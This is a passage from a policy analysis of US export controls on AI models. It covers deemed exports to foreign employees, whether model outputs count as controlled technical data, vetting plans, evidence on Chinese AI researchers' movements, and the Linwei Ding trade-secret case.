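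An agency can change its position, but the letter's legal grounds do not support the change very well. The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both provisions regulate exports and other transfers, so they apply only if access to a model counts as one. Mayer Brown add that the letter never identified the item whose development, production or use required the two models, as the definition of technology seems to require. The definition does list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI models.

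Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill only suggests that the power is missing, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The November 2026 rule is probably better evidence, because BIS could have declared remote use to be an export but instead attached the licence requirement to the chips on their way to the data centre. Wiley conclude that the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

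A worldwide ban is even harder to defend for employees than for users. Section 744.22 is about particular countries. Commerce could argue that it had to cover users everywhere because Anthropic could not reliably tell a user in Toronto from one in Beijing. But an employer knows its employees' citizenship, so Commerce could have named the countries that worried it.

Export controls may apply differently to staff who handle the weights. Someone who can copy the weight files has the whole model, while someone who tests it through an internal chat window has nearly the same access as a customer. Rozenshtein considers a control on weights the cleanest fit for export law, and says it would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. Many engineers can start a job that runs on the weights but cannot open or move the files. Whether controls apply to them would probably depend on what their permissions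 let them read or copy.

The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, so if model weights are more like object code, a company can give them to a foreign employee in California without exporting anything. BIS avoided this problem in 2025 by listing weights as technology under entry 4E091, where the E stood for technology, although the same document describes AI models as software programs. Now that the entry is gone, the question is open again. It has little practical effect for now, because releasing unlisted technology seldom needs a licence, but it would matter as soon as BIS sent another letter.

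Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the directive, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. That was one of the few kinds of argument open to Legion, because the Export Control Reform Act blocks the usual route for challenging an agency's decision. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers. No judge ruled on the merits, and Commerce remains free to send a similar letter to any other developer.

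Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category of the list, once it knows which technical features concern it. BIS used this category in 2020 for software that analyses geospatial imagery. With a published control, every developer would know the threshold in advance, and BIS could include an exemption for staff from the start.

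### When a model's answers are controlled technology

The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that what a model produces may also be controlled. Whether information counts as technology under the EAR, or as technical data under the ITAR, depends on its content, not on who or what wrote it. If a model generates a workable design for a missile guidance system, the design may be controlled even though no engineer drew it.

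The institute also tested the idea with an expert who had previously assessed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, without trying to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

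The test is good evidence that the problem exists but is of little use for estimating its size, because the institute meant it as a proof of concept and did not report how often models produce such material. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct. The institute has understandably kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The finding also rests on an expert's judgement of what the State Department would decide, and it concerns weapons data under the ITAR, not dual-use technology under the EAR.

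Models learn largely from public text, and published information is exempt. The institute argues that a model's output can still be controlled, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no publication contains, and because a reply to one user is not a publication. The second reason seems right, but the first depends on the case. A model that only restates a textbook has added nothing to control, and it takes an expert to tell whether it has done more.

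Hacking tools are the nearest example under the EAR. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections, but excludes exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. Some of what Fable 5 could write might therefore be controlled, while much of what security staff ask for would not be. Concern about a model's outputs supports requiring a licence for particular answers. Rozenshtein explains that to justify cutting off a whole model, the government has to show that the developer's filters cannot block the dangerous answers.

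If the argument is correct, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability under the export rules does not require intent, so a company could break the law because a user tricked its model. It could also break the law through internal use, because a foreign employee who gets controlled information from a model has received a deemed export. Developers use models internally before release, sometimes in more capable versions with fewer safeguards.

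### Control plans and vetting

For internal use, the institute proposes technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already have. Under such a plan, an AI company would log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, screen the people with access, restrict files and rooms, train staff in the rules and audit the results. The company could match its vetting to the access each job gives, with light checks for someone who only queries a model and much closer ones for someone who can copy weights. The institute expects such plans to reduce the risk substantially without excluding foreign talent.

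That is plausible, but it relies on experience from organisations that mostly know which documents are sensitive. A language model can produce controlled information in answer to a question about something else. The institute itself says that classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and a large laboratory's researchers may generate thousands of answers a day. Software would have to select the few answers that a person reads, and it would miss some controlled ones. The logs would also record everything the company's researchers are working on, which would make them a good target for a spy.

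When vetting a researcher, an American employer can fairly easily call a former supervisor in London, but it can do much less to check obligations to an institution in China, where the government's concern is greatest. If the employer investigates everyone of Chinese origin, it risks breaking federal law against discrimination by national origin. Basing the depth of the checks on access reduces that risk, because everyone who can copy the model weights, including Americans, then goes through the same process.

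The plan leaves a larger gap for Chinese nationals because it can restrict or record their access to controlled technology but is not a licence permitting that access. If an internal model is likely to produce weapons data, the company would need State Department approval before a Chinese employee received any, and the department's policy is to refuse licences for China. The same problem arises with a Canadian employee who once held a Chinese passport, because the ITAR's nationality test is stricter. The company would have to reliably filter weapons data from the model's output or deny both employees access to the model.

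A plan based only on the control list would also leave the company's most valuable secrets unprotected. Because training methods aren't on the list, the Chinese engineer might lose access to a model that can describe missile parts but still attend every meeting about how to train its successor. A company that wants to protect those methods has to do so voluntarily, by using confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law and by sharing the methods only with people who need to know them.

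## Talent flows to China and the effect of restrictions

Some officials and members of Congress want the government to do more than companies now do voluntarily to keep AI know-how from reaching China through foreign researchers. The case for doing this with a wider deemed-export rule holds only if four claims are all true: foreign researchers in American laboratories learn unpublished things, some of them take this knowledge to China, it speeds up Chinese AI, and a licence rule would stop the transfer without unacceptable drawbacks.

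The claim about unpublished knowledge is the easiest to accept, at least for companies. Engineers at a leading AI company know which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and little of that appears in papers. The claim is weaker for universities, which publish most of what they find, although colleagues in the laboratory still learn of results months before publication. There is much less agreement about the other three claims, and most of the data concern where researchers go.

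### Where top AI researchers come from

The best-known figures come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. The tracker is based on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022. MacroPolo treats them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and uses where they earned their undergraduate degree as a proxy for their country of origin. The table compares 2022 with 2019, when the sample was 675 people. Some of its figures come from two later accounts of the same data, Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*.

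| Share of sampled researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Undergraduate degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 56% of the researchers with Chinese degrees were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. The 2022 study did not give the same split, but the American share can be estimated. Researchers with Chinese degrees made up 38% of those at American institutions, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. American institutions had 42% of the whole sample, so Chinese-educated researchers in the United States were about 16% of it (0.38 × 0.42), or a third of everyone with a Chinese degree.

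They had also been about 16% of the sample in 2019 (0.56 × 0.29), and the conference nearly doubled in size by 2022, so the United States probably had more of these researchers in 2022. But China's pool grew much faster, and nearly all of the growth in its share was outside the United States.

Undergraduate degrees are an imperfect guide to origin, so the figures may understate China's contribution. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China but studied at Berkeley, so classifying researchers by undergraduate degree would count Wang as American.

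American suspicion of Chinese researchers cannot explain the whole shift. Indians had not faced the same suspicion, but MacroPolo found that a fifth of India's top researchers were working at home in 2022, whereas nearly all had gone abroad in 2019. Across all countries, the share of top researchers working abroad fell by 13 percentage points, to 42%. The pandemic and better jobs at home probably also account for part of China's change.

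*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at a smaller elite, chosen by number of publications, citations and a combined measure of the two. It found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14. Of all the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers, 87% still had an American affiliation in September 2022.

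### Who goes back

To measure how many people leave, a study has to start with people in the United States and follow them. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, did this with the 2019 MacroPolo sample. Of the 675 researchers, 100 had Chinese undergraduate degrees and worked or studied at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

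The sample is small, so the true share moving to China could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. Even so, there was no mass departure. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, around 90% of Chinese PhD students have historically stayed long term, and a similar share of these researchers stayed despite six years of worsening relations.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to trace the 223 researchers who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, more than half (111) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, while 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Most of the 49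 had ended up in China, and Zegart and Johnston concluded that researchers who train in the United States "are not retained."

That conclusion does not follow from this sample, because people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China. A study of them will find many who returned and few who stayed in America. It can show how much DeepSeek depended on American training, but not how often people with American training leave. Carnegie's 87% is much better evidence on that point.

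The affiliations are also doubtful. The American institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell company and ORCID, an organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. Some of these entries probably belong to other people with the same names. One of the nine authors with five or more years in America is listed as Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has long been a professor. Mixing up namesakes would exaggerate the American ties. It could also partly explain why the 49 appeared unusually accomplished, because a merged profile combines two people's citations. The database would also miss some American ties, such as those of a student who spent two years there without publishing.

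The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two more DeepSeek papers. Of 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American tie. The share who had only been at Chinese institutions was almost unchanged, even though the total number of authors had grown from 223 to 356. This is fairly strong evidence that China can train researchers of this quality itself.

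Advocates of tighter controls can point to prominent individuals. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a survey of leading figures in Chinese AI, several of whom had American training or employers. Wang Zhongyuan, who runs the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, previously worked for Facebook and Microsoft Research Asia. Such a list shows that some influential people moved to China, but it leaves out everyone who stayed in the United States. It also mixes different legal situations. Microsoft Research Asia has its headquarters in Beijing, so sharing American technology with its staff there would be an ordinary export rather than a deemed export.

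These career records don't show what knowledge researchers took with them. A researcher may return with general skill, published methods, or an employer's secrets, and the database entry would look the same. Someone can also pass on secrets without moving. Linwei Ding was running a Chinese company while still employed as an engineer at Google, and a talent tracker would have counted Ding as a researcher who stayed in the United States.

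### The Linwei Ding case

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The thefts began while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting Ding as its chief technology officer. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom networking card. By early 2023 Ding was setting up a Chinese AI company and telling investors that it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

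In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that no trial evidence tied Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors had evidence that Ding planned to work with state bodies, but it dated from the autumn of 2023, months after the uploads. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that Chhabria had complained at a hearing before the ruling that prosecutors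 never linked those plans to the uploads.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, which Ding had founded, along with the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

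The case is the best public evidence that an insider has tried to take unpublished AI know-how to China. It is much weaker evidence for a licence rule, because stealing a trade secret and making an unlicensed deemed export are different offences. A thief takes information that the owner has tried to keep secret, intending to benefit someone else, and it is a crime whatever the thief's nationality and whether or not the information is on the control list. In a deemed-export case, the employer usually breaks the law by willingly showing listed technology to a foreign employee, who may have done nothing wrong and may never pass it on.

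None of the fourteen charges against Ding was for an export violation. Google probably didn't need a licence to give Ding most of this material. BIS exempts deemed exports of the main technology for designing advanced AI chips, and most software for coordinating finished chips is not on the control list. Sharing some know-how about processor cores might have required a licence, unless Ding was a permanent resident.

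A wider rule might not have helped either. If Google had applied for a licence when it hired Ding in 2019, BIS would have examined his background three years before his first known contact with the Chinese company. BIS would have had to refuse nearly all Chinese applicants to be sure of refusing him. A limit on copying confidential files to personal accounts would have addressed the theft more directly, and it would work equally well for employees of any nationality.

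Supporters of stricter controls can fairly reply that prosecution comes after the files are gone, and that a sentence of less than a year does little to deter someone who hopes to found a company with the files.

### Whether the knowledge speeds up Chinese AI

The claim that transferred know-how has advanced China's AI is the hardest to test. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding stole secrets, but not that anyone in China built a better computer with them. Nobody can measure how much returning researchers have contributed, because nobody can observe the progress China would have made without them.

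The most suggestive case is Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Carnegie's sample who left. Yang studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Yang's American training plausibly helped. But Yang's best-known work in America was published, so a Chinese laboratory could read it and the fundamental-research exclusion would probably have covered it. The United States also benefits, since many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out.

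China can also learn from American AI without relying on foreign employees. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the White House has accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Restricting who may work in American laboratories would not prevent this. If distillation and published papers already supply most of what Chinese companies need, the secrets a returning engineer knows add less. They would matter most for problems that outsiders cannot solve by studying a finished model, such as keeping a very large training run stable.

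### Chinese nationals at the national laboratories

In June 2026, two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, raised a similar concern about the Energy Department's national laboratories, which do research on AI and advanced computing as well as nuclear security. They asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to curb Chinese nationals' access. Their letter, as reported in IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026), cited department data showing that in fiscal 2025 Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short-term visits and held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 formal employment positions. They also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

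The senators called this "a systemic exposure of our National Labs". They argued that China's National Intelligence Law requires its citizens to help the intelligence services on request. This is a reason to consider nationality rather than conduct, because even an honest researcher could later come under pressure.

The figures measure contact, not how much sensitive knowledge anyone gained. Adding them together would be a mistake, because one person may make several visits or use a facility many times. The employment figure may also include permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover. The senators asked whether any of these people could see controlled technology. A count of those who can would be more useful than the current figures, because much of the laboratories' unclassified work is fundamental research that needs no export licence.

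Cotton and Lee had already written to the department in January with nine other senators. In March 2025, they also introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access to the laboratories by nationals of adversarial countries, whether or not the research was on the control list. It would therefore exclude more people than the deemed-export rule does, including many whose work the laboratories plan to publish.

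### What restrictions cost

Researchers have not measured the effect of a broad deemed-export rule on AI, because the United States has never had one. The closest evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, and from visa limits in the same period. The programme targeted economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed ties to China. Many of the prominent cases collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them.

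*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses publication records to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose by about 75% after the programme began, and about two thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese-American researchers, 61% had thought about leaving. It is hard to say how many would have left anyway, because the study mainly compares earlier years with later ones, which include the pandemic and rapid growth in Chinese science.

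*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) makes a better comparison, between the change among ethnically Chinese students and the change among other students over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16% less likely to enter an American PhD programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2% to 6%.

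The study covers science and engineering in general, but it fits the AI data quite well. Established researchers mostly stay, while fewer new ones arrive. The study measures the overall effect of rising tension, including the one-year visas that the State Department introduced in 2018 for Chinese graduate students in some technical fields, and cannot isolate any single policy. A presidential proclamation in May 2020 went further and barred graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. CSET estimated at the time that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

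*AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes the competition for AI talent as largely zero-sum. On this view, when the United States fails to attract a Chinese-born researcher, it loses that person's work and China gains it. Flynn and colleagues found that some of the students went to third countries, however, so a US loss is not always China's gain. A student who never comes to the United States also never learns an American company's secrets, but the example of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers suggests that such a student can still become a capable researcher in China.

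A rule that drives people away can increase the transfer it is supposed to prevent. Suppose that ten out of every 100 Chinese researchers would leave for China anyway, as in Carnegie's sample, and that each knows an equal amount of secret information. If a licence rule prompted five more to leave, it would have to reduce what each of the fifteen knows by a third to keep the total from rising. America would also lose the work that the extra five would have done there. These numbers are illustrative, but a rule that affects many people and protects few secrets would probably not offset the departures it causes.

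### A few people with the most sensitive access

The best security argument against taking reassurance from the 87% stay rate is that knowledge is not spread equally. One person who can copy a model's weights could do more damage than hundreds who know only their own part of a project, and that person could be among the ten who left. Those ten were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

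But influence is different from access to secrets. Licensing can keep a file or a method from someone, but it cannot remove the talent that makes someone like Yang a successful founder. Ding was a software engineer, not a star researcher, and would probably not have appeared in any study of elite talent. The security argument is therefore strongest when it concerns what a job lets someone see or copy.

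Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* accepts this argument and expects graded vetting to confine licence applications to a small set of roles. Fewer people would then have a reason to leave. Before the June 2026 executive order, administration officials floated a much broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models altogether, but they dropped the idea from the order after companies objected.
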